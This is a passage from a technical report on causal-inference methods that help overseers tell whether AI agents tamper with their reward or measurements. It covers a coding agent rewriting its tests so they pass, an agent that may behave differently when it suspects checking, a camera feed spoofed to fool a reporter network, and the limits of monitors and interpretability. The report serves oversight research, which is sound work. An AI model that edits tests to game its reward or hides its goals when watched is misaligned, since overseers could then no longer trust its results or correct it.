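Recent work has made these methods usable in more cases. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, prove formulas for actions and outcomes with any finite number of values, whereas Tian and Pearl's formulas covered only actions and outcomes with two values. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) lets researchers narrow the bounds using whatever they know about a system's structure, even if they cannot draw the full causal diagram.

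### Bounds on indirect effects

The same methods apply to the indirect effects in the definition of an instrumental control incentive. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) notes that Robins and Thomas Richardson derived bounds in 2010 without the usual cross-world assumption.

The bounds are sometimes narrow even without assuming that the noise is independent. In the noisy rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, a pushed rock reaches the goal area 80% of the time, and stepping on the rock tile changes the setting to +1 in 90% of attempts. If the noise is independent, combining the pushed rock with the other action's setting gives an average reward of 0.64. Without that assumption, the rock's arrival and the +1 setting could coincide in anywhere from 70% to 80% of cases, so the average reward is between 0.6 and 0.8. The agent averages −0.8 when it leaves the setting alone, so the effect through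 the setting is between 1.4 and 1.6, compared with 1.44 under independence.

The checker in models M and N is a harder case. The state is 1 in two-thirds of cases under action 0 and in one-third under action 1. The share of cases in which it would be 1 under at least one of the actions is therefore between two-thirds and 1. If the agent takes action 0 while the checker gives its reading for action 1, the average reward is between 5/6 and 1, compared with the usual 5/6, so the effect is between 0 and 1/6. Overseers cannot tell whether the agent has an incentive on the checker, but they know that any such incentive is weak compared with the one on the lamp sensor, whose effect is at least 0.8. They can therefore rank the two incentives without knowing the exact strength of either, which they could not do from a causal diagram alone.

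*Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) recommends reporting a range even when it is wide and includes zero, because it shows how much of a conclusion comes from the data and how much from the assumption. Researchers often treat such a range as uninformative. The usual alternative is a sensitivity analysis, in which researchers use prior knowledge to set a limit on how badly the assumption could fail.

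Much of this work comes from medicine. According to *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects*, Arvid Sjölander showed in 2009 that randomising a treatment is enough to bound its natural direct effect, the part that does not pass through the mediating variable, and that the range can exclude zero. Miles, Kanki and colleagues (2015) extended such bounds to mediating variables with more than two values in *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect*. They studied how much the effect of antiretroviral drugs on treatment failure in a Nigerian HIV programme depended on whether patients took the drugs as prescribed, and found that the answer was somewhat sensitive to the assumptions.

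### Predicting an agent in a new environment

Overseers also want to know what an agent will do in situations where nobody has tested it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well one can predict this from the agent's past behaviour.

Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent acts as if it had a structural causal model of the world and chose the action with the highest expected utility under that model. Overseers record the utility, which lies between 0 and 1. An agent is *grounded* in an environment if its model gives the correct probabilities for what follows each action there. Bellot and colleagues suggest that groundedness may be a reasonable assumption for an agent trained by reinforcement learning in that environment. But two models that match completely in the tested environment can still give different predictions elsewhere.

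In the new environment, something sets a variable *Z* to the value *z*. The agent's *preference gap* between actions *d* and *e* is the expected utility of *d* minus that of *e* under its own model of the new environment. Overseers can rule out *e* if some alternative *d* has a positive gap over *e* in every model that fits the data.

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when this is possible. Let *c* be the information the agent has when it chooses. For each action, overseers can estimate three quantities from the tested environment:

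- *a* is how often *c* and *Z* = *z* occur together.
- *b* is how often *Z* has some other value.
- *m* is the average utility when *c* and *Z* = *z* occur together.

Overseers can rule out *e* if and only if, for some *d*,

*m*(*d*)*a*(*d*) / (*a*(*d*) + *b*(*d*)) − (*m*(*e*)*a*(*e*) + *b*(*e*)) / (*a*(*e*) + *b*(*e*)) > 0

The left side is the smallest preference gap that fits the data. The formula is easier to interpret if the agent has no information before it acts, because both denominators then equal 1. The data determine the utility in cases where *Z* already had the value *z*. In the other cases, the agent's model could imply anything about what would happen if *Z* were set to *z*, and at worst *d* would always bring a utility of 0 and *e* would always bring 1.

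Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Blood pressure is at a certain level in 40% of patients. Among those patients, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The developers now want to use the system on people who take a second drug that holds everyone's blood pressure at that level. The smallest gap in favour of treatment 1 is

0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4

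and the smallest gap in favour of treatment 0 is

0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8

Bellot and colleagues give two models that fit the data equally well. In one, treatment 1 would help 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 would help 20%. In the other, treatment 1 would help 40% and treatment 0 would help 80%. The data narrow the gap in favour of treatment 1 from a possible −1 to 1 down to −0.4 to 0.8, but that range includes both negative and positive values, so overseers cannot rule out either treatment.

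Less information about the new environment makes prediction harder. If the agent learns that the process behind a variable has changed, but not how, the gap between any two actions could be anywhere from −1 to 1, whatever the agent did before, so overseers cannot rule anything out. Some facts about the new environment may help. If all parties know that 90% of the new patients will have that level of blood pressure, the lower limits are −0.55 and −1, so the data again exclude the strongest possible preference for treatment 0.

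Small errors in the agent's model also matter. Bellot and colleagues let the model's probabilities differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 and searched at random for the worst case. They found gaps of −0.55 and −0.88, just short of the limits of −0.6 and −0.9. The results also assume unlimited data and a system without feedback loops.

### The threshold for ruling out tampering

Applied to the coding agent, the theorem gives a simple test. Suppose the test file is writable in a share *q* of the recorded runs, whichever action the agent takes, and will be writable in every run of the new environment. Overseers want to rule out an attempt to edit the tests, and the alternative is to repair the program. The agent has no other information when it chooses. The condition becomes

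*q* × *m*(repair) − *q* × *m*(edit) − (1 − *q*) > 0

which rearranges to

*m*(repair) − *m*(edit) > (1 − *q*) / *q*

Repairs must therefore have done better than edits by more than (1 − *q*)/*q* in the runs where the file was writable. Utility lies between 0 and 1, so this lead cannot exceed 1, and the condition can be met only if *q* is above one half.

| Runs with a writable test file | Lead that repairs must exceed |
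|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 (impossible) |
| 50% | 1 (impossible) |
| 60% | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.05 |

This is a problem for overseers who rely on logs, because they worry most about opportunities that were rare during testing. If the file was writable in 1% of runs, repairs would need a lead of more than 99.

The threshold is high because the agent may believe that the runs with a writable file were unusual. For example, engineers may have left the file open only on easy tasks, where repairs nearly always worked. Overseers can avoid the problem by making the file writable themselves and letting the agent learn what each action leads to in that setting. Once the agent is grounded in this way, any lead for repairs is enough. Bellot and colleagues prove that testing only some of the changes in the new environment never widens the range and may narrow it.

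The test also requires data on both actions. If the agent never tried to edit the tests, overseers can't compute the average utility of edits from its logs. They can measure that average by submitting edits of their own, but then they must assume that the agent's model is right about an action the agent never took.

More seriously, the agent may care about something other than the recorded utility. Bellot and colleagues consider an agent whose own notion of a patient's health agrees with the measured one in at least 90% of cases where the measurement indicates health. Under this assumption, the lower limits in the medical example fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If nothing links the agent's goal to the measurement, both fall to −1.

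These figures look only a little worse than −0.4 and −0.8, but the formula behind them is

0.9 × (share of cases with *Z* = *z* and a good measured outcome under *d*) − 1

which can never be positive. Under this assumption alone, overseers cannot rule out any action, however much data they have. The assumption limits how often the agent counts a measured success as a failure, but not how often it counts a measured failure as a success. A tampering agent can satisfy it easily. If overseers measure whether the program is correct and the agent cares only about passing the tests, nearly every measured success is also a success for the agent. So is a broken program with rewritten tests.

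Overseers therefore also need an assumption about how often the agent's goal is met when the measured goal is not. If at most 10% of measured failures met the medical AI's goal, the first limit would rise from −0.64 to −0.46.

Bellot and colleagues also give a bound on harm, but the formula they print is wrong. They define the harm of an action, relative to a default, as the probability that the default would have succeeded where the action fails. If the default succeeds with probability *s*₀ and the action with probability *s*₁, the standard limits are

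max(0, *s*₀ − *s*₁) ≤ harm ≤ min(*s*₀, 1 − *s*₁)

The paper instead prints max(0, *s*₀ + *s*₁ − 1) and min(*s*₀, *s*₁), which are the limits on the probability that both actions would succeed. If both actions always succeed, there is no harm, but the printed lower limit is 1. The error is also large in ordinary cases. Suppose a coding agent produces a correct program on 90% of tasks when it leaves the tests alone and on 80% when it edits them. Then on between 10% and 20% of all tasks, it would succeed if it left the tests alone but fail if it edited them. The printed limits are 70% and 80%.

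### Ranking agents by their willingness to game

Overseers who can audit only a few agents may just want to know which to audit first. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, study this problem for companies whose payments are calculated from data they report. In the United States, private health insurers receive more public money for enrollees with more diagnoses, so they can profit by reporting extraneous ones. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that this costs taxpayers over $12 billion a year. In this report's terms, the practice is closer to gaming than to tampering, but identifying it is a similar problem because the auditor sees what each agent reported, not what was true.

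Each agent *p* has a true rate *t*, such as the share of its enrollees who really have diabetes, and chooses a reported rate *x* to maximise

payout(*x*) − *λ*ₚ × cost(*x* − *t*)

The *deterrence parameter* *λ*ₚ is the agent's reluctance to game, so the worst offenders have the lowest values. The auditor knows *x* but not *t*, so it can't tell whether a high reported rate comes from heavy gaming or from sick enrollees. Chang and colleagues prove that the reported rate puts a lower limit on *λ*ₚ but no upper limit, since the agent may not be gaming at all.

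They show with an example why auditors should not rank agents by this lower limit. In the example, the payout equals the reported rate and the cost is the square of the exaggeration, so each agent does best by reporting *t* + 1/(2*λ*ₚ).

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence parameter | 10 | 30 |
| True rate | 5% | 12% |
| Reported rate | 10% | 13.7% |
| Lower limit on the parameter | 5 | 3.66 |

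The lower limit on an agent's reluctance to game comes from assuming that the true rate is zero and every reported case is false, which gives 1/(2*x*). Agent 1 is a third as reluctant to game as Agent 2, but Agent 2 looks like the worse offender because its enrollees are sicker, which makes its lower limit smaller.

An auditor can recover the correct order by comparing what each agent would have reported for the same enrollees. For agent 1's enrollees, agent 1 reports 10% and agent 2 would have reported 6.7%. For agent 2's enrollees, agent 1 would have reported 17% and agent 2 reports 13.7%. Agent 1 reports more in both cases. Chang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this causal comparison always ranks agents correctly, even though the parameters remain unknown.

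Auditors cannot move enrollees between companies, so they have to estimate these figures from similar people enrolled with different companies. The ranking therefore depends on assumptions about both the agents and the data:

- All agents face the same payout and cost functions. The payout rises with the reported rate, with constant or diminishing returns, and the cost rises ever more steeply with the size of the exaggeration.
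- The true rate depends only on recorded characteristics of the enrollees, and gaming explains every remaining difference between agents.
- No unrecorded factor affects both which company people join and what it reports about them.
- People with any given set of characteristics could have enrolled with any of the companies.

Chang and colleagues call two of these conditions, that agents maximise utility and that no unrecorded factor interferes, "statistically unverifiable". A company that diagnoses its patients more carefully would also appear to game the system more.

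In simulations built to satisfy its assumptions, the causal method worked well when the agents' populations differed strongly. Auditing the seven highest-ranked of 20 agents caught 86% of the five worst offenders on average, compared with 52% for a method that looks for unusual data. Ranking agents by payout alone could do worse than choosing at random. When the populations were alike, the causal method did no better than looking for unusual data.

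The evidence from real data is weak. Chang and colleagues applied the method to 37,893 people in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, treating each state as an agent and using new diabetes diagnoses as the outcome. They had no true ranking to check against, so they compared their ranking with 104 statistics about health care in each state. Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit providers, which researchers already suspected of encouraging false diagnoses. But the strongest correlation was only 0.294, and it was the only one of the five with a *p*-value below 0.05. About five of 104 unrelated statistics would be expected to fall below that level by chance. A state also does not choose its diagnoses the way a company does.

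Part of the problem is easier for AI agents, because overseers can give every model the same tasks and don't need to find comparable populations. They can also choose tasks on which the true rate is known, such as the *ImpossibleBench* tasks, where it is zero because no honest solution can pass. On these tasks, the lower limit on the deterrence parameter becomes its exact value if overseers know the payout and cost functions.

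The assumption that cheating is equally difficult for every model is harder to defend. One model may cheat less than another because it is more reluctant, or because it is worse at finding a way to cheat. A ranking by cheating rate is still useful for deciding which model to audit first, but it may change as the weaker models improve. It also doesn't show whether even the best-ranked model is safe enough to use, because that depends on how often the model cheats, not only on its rank.

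### Choosing experiments that narrow the range

When a range is too wide for a decision, overseers need to choose what to find out next. In *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification*, Maringgele and Etesami (2026) rank possible experiments by *epistemic potency*, the amount by which an experiment is guaranteed to narrow the range, whatever its result.

In one of their examples, logs alone leave a range 0.6 wide. Trying either of two actions guarantees a width of at most 0.5, and trying both guarantees at most 0.4. But requiring a guarantee can be too strict. In the logs of the coding agent with an open or locked test file, between 0% and 30% of tasks pass only with the file open. Neither trial, nor both together, is guaranteed to narrow this range, because some possible results would leave it unchanged. But the trial with the file always locked found a pass rate of 50%,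 which does narrow it. Tasks whose file was already locked in the logs account for 40 of those 50 percentage points, so tasks whose file was open would contribute only 10 points if locked, compared with the 20 they contributed when open. At least 10% of all tasks must therefore pass only with the file open. Adding the trial with the file always open does not narrow the range further.

Maringgele and Etesami also let analysts include assumptions among the options, each with a cost, just like experiments. Their main example uses a US health survey to estimate how much physical activity reduces the risk of diabetes. From the survey alone, the effect could be anywhere between −0.445 and 0.419, so activity could help or harm. They assign a cost of 2 to a trial that sets people's physical activity, and a cost of 1 to learning how often activity causes diabetes in someone who would otherwise have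 avoided it. Trials on other variables also cost 1, but none of them is guaranteed to narrow the range. With a budget of 1, the method therefore selects learning how often activity causes diabetes. If it never does, the range becomes 0.074 to 0.419, and activity must help on average.

But no trial can answer that, because it would require observing the same person both with and without exercise. In practice, the analyst would assume monotonicity, and the method would select that assumption because the analyst gave it a low penalty.

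The calculations are also demanding. A diagram with seven yes-or-no variables allows 16,384 experiments, and finding the best combination within a budget is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Maringgele and Etesami therefore first discard experiments the diagram shows are useless, such as those whose results the logs already determine. This removed an average of 74% of candidates on random diagrams and 63% on standard test networks. Even so, evaluating the remaining 48 experiments on 26 diagrams of only five variables took 1.1 hours. The method also requires a correct diagram.

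Sometimes a different kind of experiment helps more than a larger one. Raghavan and Bareinboim simulated a counselling programme for drug addiction. Ordinary data put the average benefit of counselling everyone between −1.3 and 1.6, so it could be helpful or harmful. They then recorded which participants would have received counselling anyway, and afterwards randomised who got it. The benefit was between 5.7 and 11.6 for people who would not have received it, and between −2.5 and −0.1 for those who would have. The programme should therefore counsel only the first group, even though the exact benefit for each group is still unknown.

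Overseers can look for similar differences among runs in which they randomly block or allow a coding agent's edits. Blocking edits may lead to honest repairs in some runs that would otherwise have failed, but stop the agent from correcting a defective test in others. If overseers record which tests are defective, they can estimate separate ranges for runs with and without defective tests and decide where to keep the block.

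## The view that behaviour does not reveal the agent's goal

Bellot and colleagues could sometimes rule out actions when overseers had recorded what the agent was maximising, but never when nothing linked the agent's goal to what overseers had recorded. The fifth view holds that overseers usually lack this link. They know what they rewarded, but the trained agent may have learned another goal or may pursue the rewarded one badly, and its actions can look the same in both cases.

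The definition of an instrumental control incentive covers only optimal policies, so overseers who correctly diagnose a setup can still be wrong about a trained agent. The agent may always repair the program, even where rewriting the tests is the only optimal policy. Or it may have learned to edit tests on harder tasks and continue to do so where the setup gives no incentive to control the test file.

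### Goals and planners

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer an agent's reward function from its actions. It normally assumes some link between the two, for example that the agent nearly always takes the best action. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes an agent as a reward function and a *planner*, any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's skill, mistakes and biases.

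"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is short, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. The proof assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy, so more data would not help.

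Suppose the coding agent edits the test file in every recorded run. All of these pairs fit:

| What the agent wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| A pass | Takes the best action for its goal |
| A correct program | Takes what seems the best action, but has misread the task and thinks the tests are out of date |
| Nothing | Edits the tests whatever its goal |
| A fail | Takes the worst action for its goal |

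The first two rows are the explanations that overseers most want to tell apart. Overseers could tell the agent that the tests are correct and see whether it stops editing them. If it continues, it may want the pass, or it may have misread the new message as well. If it stops, it may now understand the task, or it may want a pass and suspect that someone is checking. Overseers can choose between the explanations if they decide in advance what each one predicts, but those predictions are assumptions about the planner.

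Preferring the simplest pair does not identify the agent's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair. Anyone who has the pair can compute the policy in one more step, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pair in the third row takes barely more to describe than the policy, which makes it one of the simplest. Simplicity does not rule out the fourth row either, because two minus signs are enough to turn "wants a pass and plans well" into "wants a fail and plans as badly as possible". These results hold in any programming language that can express such basic operations briefly.

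Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than these degenerate ones. Their evidence concerns humans, whose biases are intricate and whose judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person. The argument may be weaker for software. If engineers wrote an explicit search procedure and an explicit reward function, the source code would contain a short and reasonable pair, but a trained neural network has no such code.

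Overseers who only want to forecast an agent's actions could use any pair that matches its whole policy. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about this result, notes that people can use either of two physical theories that make identical predictions. But overseers have usually seen only part of the policy, and pairs that agree on that part may differ elsewhere. The choice of pair also matters if they want to act on the inferred goal, for example by training another system to pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that without assumptions about the planner, nobody can rule out that doing so would cause at least half of the worst possible loss.

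### What stays ambiguous when the planner is known

Even with unlimited data and a correct assumption about the planner, some of the reward remains undetermined. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out exactly how much for several kinds of data. For example, the policy of a *Boltzmann-rational* agent, which takes every action sometimes and better actions more often, leaves two kinds of ambiguity about the reward.

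First, the policy depends on the average reward of an action, not on how that average divides among the possible outcomes. Suppose the coding agent values a repair at 0.6, and overseers detect half of all edits to the tests. Two goals would then produce the same behaviour:

| | Undetected edit | Detected edit | Average if half are detected | Average if none are detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to get away with the edit | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
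| Wants overseers to notice a bad test | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both agents favour repairs while overseers detect half of the edits. If detection stops, the first agent will favour edits and the second will favour repairs even more strongly. Overseers cannot tell the two agents apart by collecting more runs at the old detection rate. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action has different effects in the new environment, its average reward there could have any value.

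Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the inferred reward can be as wrong as possible even after a tiny change. For example, suppose an undetected edit is worth *K* and a detected one is worth 1 − *K*. If overseers detect half of the edits, the average is 0.5 whatever *K* is. If they detect 49%, the average is 0.49 + 0.02*K*, which is 20.49 when *K* is 1,000 and −19.51 when *K* is −1,000.

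This depends on allowing extreme rewards. If overseers can assume that every outcome is worth between 0 and 1, the average at 49% detection must lie between 0.49 and 0.51, and the agent will still favour repairs. With no detection, the average could be anywhere from 0 to 1. So the assumption helps when the environment changes slightly, but not when monitoring disappears, which is the change overseers worry about most.

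The second ambiguity concerns when the reward arrives. An agent with a *discount factor* of 0.9 values a reward one step away at 90% of an immediate one. It behaves the same whether it values the edit itself at 0.9 or values only the pass that follows, at 1. If the discount factor were 0.5, the edit would still be worth 0.9 in the first case but only 0.5 in the second. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward inferred under one discount factor can also be as wrong as possible under another.

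They then find that if overseers assume the agent is perfectly optimal, the inference tolerates no error in that assumption. If overseers instead assume a Boltzmann planner and are wrong, they can still learn which policies are best for the agent's goal, provided the agent has some chance of taking every action and takes the best one most often. To rank all policies correctly, overseers can be wrong only about how strongly the agent favours better actions. An agent that has misread its task fails even the looser condition, because the action it takes most often is a bad one for its own goal.

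### Recovering the goal from several environments

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lets the experimenter choose the environments. The method first finds the states the agent values most and least by offering it choices between pairs of states. For each remaining state, it then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Suppose the coding agent values an honest pass most and a failure least. If it prefers a pass with altered tests to a 79% chance of an honest pass, but not to an 81% chance, then the altered pass is worth about 0.8 to it on a scale from 0 to 1.

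The method needs few environments because one environment can test all the states at once. For 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01, about 27 environments are enough. But the agent must act optimally in every environment, its reward must depend only on the state, and the experimenter must control what every action does. Amin and Singh call such complete control unrealistic. Also, no number of environments can rule out an agent that values all states equally, since any behaviour is optimal for it.

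Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, need only two environments, or one environment with two discount factors. They assume that the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, and that the observer knows the size *λ* of this bonus, the discount factor *γ* and the probability *P* of every transition. If the agent takes action *a* in state *s* with probability *π*(*a*|*s*), the rewards that explain its policy are

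reward(*s*, *a*) = *λ* log *π*(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − *γ* Σ *P*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) *v*(*s*′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′. The function *v* is the long-run value of each state, and the policy does not restrict it at all. With ten states and three actions, for instance, there are 30 unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only 20 independent numbers, which leaves one free value for each state.

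A second policy, learned for the same reward under a different discount factor or different dynamics, gives a second set of equations. Cao and colleagues prove that the two sets together determine the reward up to a constant, as long as the actions' effects vary enough between states. If no reward satisfies both sets, overseers would at least learn that some assumption was false.

Overseers can meet the practical conditions more easily for software than for people, because they can build simulated environments and choose the discount factor used in training. It is harder to ensure that one agent has the same goal in both environments and responds optimally in each. If they retrain the agent, its goal may change along with its environment, and they may recover the goal of the training process, as in *Discovering Agents*. If they only describe the new environment in the prompt, the agent may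 not believe the description or act on it. Both theorems also assume a planner, so neither resolves the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe, which they point out remains even when the agent is observed in more environments.

### Recovering the agent's model of the world

Overseers could also try to find out what an agent expects its actions to do. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, and that its choices reveal the model.

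Suppose an agent bets on whether a program is correct, and earns 1 if the bet is right and 0 if it is wrong. Overseers want to know how likely the agent thinks the program is to work after a change of compiler. They tell it that with probability *q* they will install a program known to be correct, and otherwise they will only change the compiler. If the agent's estimate is *p*, it should bet on "correct" when *q* + (1 − *q*)*p* is above ½. If it switches to that bet at *q* = 0.375, then *p* = 0.2.

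With enough such mixtures, overseers can reconstruct the causal diagram and its probabilities in almost all environments. The reconstruction is exact if the agent is optimal, and for a nearly optimal agent the error grows in proportion to how far the agent is from optimal. This requires that overseers know the agent's utility function, that the agent do well under every mixture, and that its decision not affect anything that influences its utility. By the path criterion, the last condition rules out any incentive to tamper.

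Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do without that premise. They consider an agent that can pursue goals made of up to *n* successive steps, and that succeeds at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible agent. Overseers let it choose between two incompatible goals, and its choice indicates which one is more achievable. From such choices they can estimate the probability *P* that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

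√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

If *P* is ½ and *δ* is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.02 for goals of 1,001 steps. Applying this method to a coding agent could reveal whether its policy contains accurate information about what happens after it edits the tests. But Richens and colleagues prove that no method can recover anything useful about these probabilities from an agent that is competent only at goals it can achieve with its next action.

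The environment must have a finite number of states and fixed rules, the agent must observe it fully, and every state must be reachable from every other. A small simulated environment may meet these conditions, but a real computer may not, since an agent that deletes the only copy of a file cannot get it back.

The result of Richens and colleagues also requires the agent to pursue the goals that overseers give it. They use a known goal to find the agent's model of the world, whereas inverse reinforcement learning uses a known model to find an unknown goal. Overseers who cannot tell whether an agent wants a pass or has misread its task know neither the agent's goal nor its model.

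### The reporter problem

If an agent's behaviour does not reveal its goal, overseers can look inside its network, where they might at least find out what it knows. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described the main obstacle to this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief might steal the diamond and put a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. The system would correctly predict that the camera will show a diamond, even if its internal state also registers the theft.

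The overseers therefore train a second network, the *reporter*, to read the system's internal state and report whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where people know the answer. An honest reporter, which reports what the internal state indicates about the diamond, would fit these cases, but so would a reporter that predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ when someone has tampered with the camera well enough to fool people, and the training data contain no correct labels for such cases.

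Penalising complicated reporters may not help, because translating the system's concepts into human ones could be harder than predicting what a person would think. Christiano and colleagues considered many other training methods and described how each might still produce the wrong reporter. They looked for worst cases, so their argument does not establish how often this would happen in practice.

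*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, published in 2023 by Fabien Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, tests whether detectors can identify tampering in four text datasets. In each dataset, several measurements are meant to show whether something happened. Detectors can learn from easy cases whose measurements are trustworthy. They must then identify which of the harder cases, where every measurement is positive, got that result through tampering. The best methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but left clear room for improvement.

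Alex Mallen and colleagues, also in 2023, trained language models to give systematically wrong answers when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations could still often recover the right answer. The best classifier closed 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. These models had learned to answer wrongly on a cue, so the right answer may have been easier to find than in a model that had learned to deceive its overseers.

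Progress since then has been uneven. In 2025, Oliver Daniels and colleagues addressed the two-reporter problem by training several classifiers that agree on the labelled cases but disagree on some of the unlabelled ones. Their method was competitive on the measurement-tampering benchmark without using the untrusted measurements. It gives overseers several candidate classifiers, but they still need a reason to trust one over another. Also in 2025, David Johnston and colleagues tested many ways of flagging unusual internal activity in models like Mallen's. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

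### Reconstructing the reward

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, try to recover the goal that a language model learned from human feedback. They collect responses from the model before and after this training. A separate network then learns to pick out the trained model's response from a set in which all the others came from the earlier model. Ideally, its score for a response equals

*β* × log(probability after training / probability before training) + a constant for each prompt

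where *β* is the strength of the training penalty for departing from the earlier model. Beigi and colleagues use a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that splits a network's activations into simpler features, to break this score into parts. They then flag features that contribute unusually strongly to the score on a small set of known hacks.

The reconstructed scores correlated with the true rewards at 0.89 or higher, and the flagged features detected hacked responses with a precision above 90%. This is useful for finding more hacks of a known kind. The experiments covered a synthetic reward, overlong answers and needless refusals, which are closer to gaming than to tampering.

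The autoencoder analyses the separate scoring network, which has learned only from the agent's responses, so this method also does not look inside the agent. If a coding agent edits the tests in 5% of runs before training and 40% afterwards, the logarithm in the formula is about 2.1, whether the agent wants to pass the tests or has learned to misread the task. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many reward functions fit the same policy, and aim only for one that explains how training changed the model's behaviour.

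### Whether interpretability findings are unique

The flagged features may not be unique either. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. For one large autoencoder trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Two teams could therefore analyse the same network and attribute a hack to different features.

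Maxime Méloux and colleagues found a similar problem that year in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Different parts of the same network could each reproduce its behaviour, and a single part could have several interpretations. The usual standards for a good explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

Denis Sutter and colleagues proved a more general result, also in 2025. Researchers often test whether a network implements an algorithm by matching its activations to the algorithm's variables and checking that changes to one have the expected effect on the other. If the matching can be arbitrarily complex, under mild conditions any network can be matched to any algorithm. In one experiment, language models with random weights could be matched perfectly to an algorithm on a task they could not perform. Like the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's work, the matching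 can make every explanation fit if researchers have enough freedom in choosing it. Researchers can require a simple, linear matching, but they then assume that the network stores information in that form.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts what a network will do and helps people control it. For the coding agent, overseers could suppress a suspicious feature and measure whether the agent edits fewer tests on new tasks. If it does, they have found a way to reduce the edits, even if suppressing another feature would have worked as well. But they still would not know whether the feature represented a desire to pass or a mistaken belief that the tests were out of date, because suppressing either could reduce the edits.

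## Can overseers test the diagram they assume?

All the views rely on some causal structure, except the view that behaviour does not reveal an agent's goal. The path criterion needs a complete diagram. Restoring the test file measures a controlled effect only if the restoration changes nothing else that affects the score. Some bounds need no diagram, but the narrower ones usually do. Data can refute some of these assumptions, but no data can test others.

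### Testing a missing arrow

A missing arrow in a causal diagram is a stronger claim than an arrow, and data can refute it. In the coding agent's diagram, no arrow runs directly from the action to the reward, so once overseers know the program and the test file, knowing the action should not help them predict the reward any better. Suppose two groups of runs end with the same program and test file, but the runs in which the agent used a certain command pass more often. Then the diagram is missing an arrow it needs, perhaps because the command altered the scoring script.

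The program DAGitty can list such predictions. According to its manual, *Drawing and Analyzing Causal DAGs with DAGitty* (2015), it shows only those that involve no unobserved variables, since nobody can check the others. Diagrams with fewer arrows generally yield more predictions and are easier to refute.

Two of the missing arrows behind the redesigned objectives of Everitt and colleagues can be tested together. If the reward settings neither affect the state of the world nor carry information about how it will change, then

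P(*S*₂ | *S*₁, *A*₁, *θ*₁) = P(*S*₂ | *S*₁, *A*₁)

where *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the current and next states, *A*₁ is the action and *θ*₁ is the current settings.

Overseers could test this in a noisy version of the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld. Suppose they log 1,000 pushes of a rock from the same starting state. The rock reaches the goal area in 400 of the 500 pushes made while the rock setting is +1, and in 300 of the 500 made while the setting is −1. The gap is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5.5, so at least one of the assumptions is false.

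Overseers cannot tell from the logs alone why the rock is blocked more often when the setting is −1. Users who dislike rocks may both choose −1 and stand in the rock's way, so their preferences affect the setting and the state. Or a bystander may read the setting from a screen and block the rock only when it is −1, so the setting itself affects the state. Overseers can separate these explanations by choosing the setting with a coin toss before each push. If the difference disappears, the users' preferences caused it. If it remains, the setting affects the state, and neither version of current-reward-function optimisation is safe to rely on.

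Finding no gap would be weaker evidence. With 500 pushes in each group, overseers could easily miss an effect of two points, and they would learn nothing about states they did not try. Effects can also cancel out, as the button's effect on the lamp did in model B. *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) cites a proof that such cancellations have zero probability under reasonable assumptions, but a programmer can create one with a single line of code.

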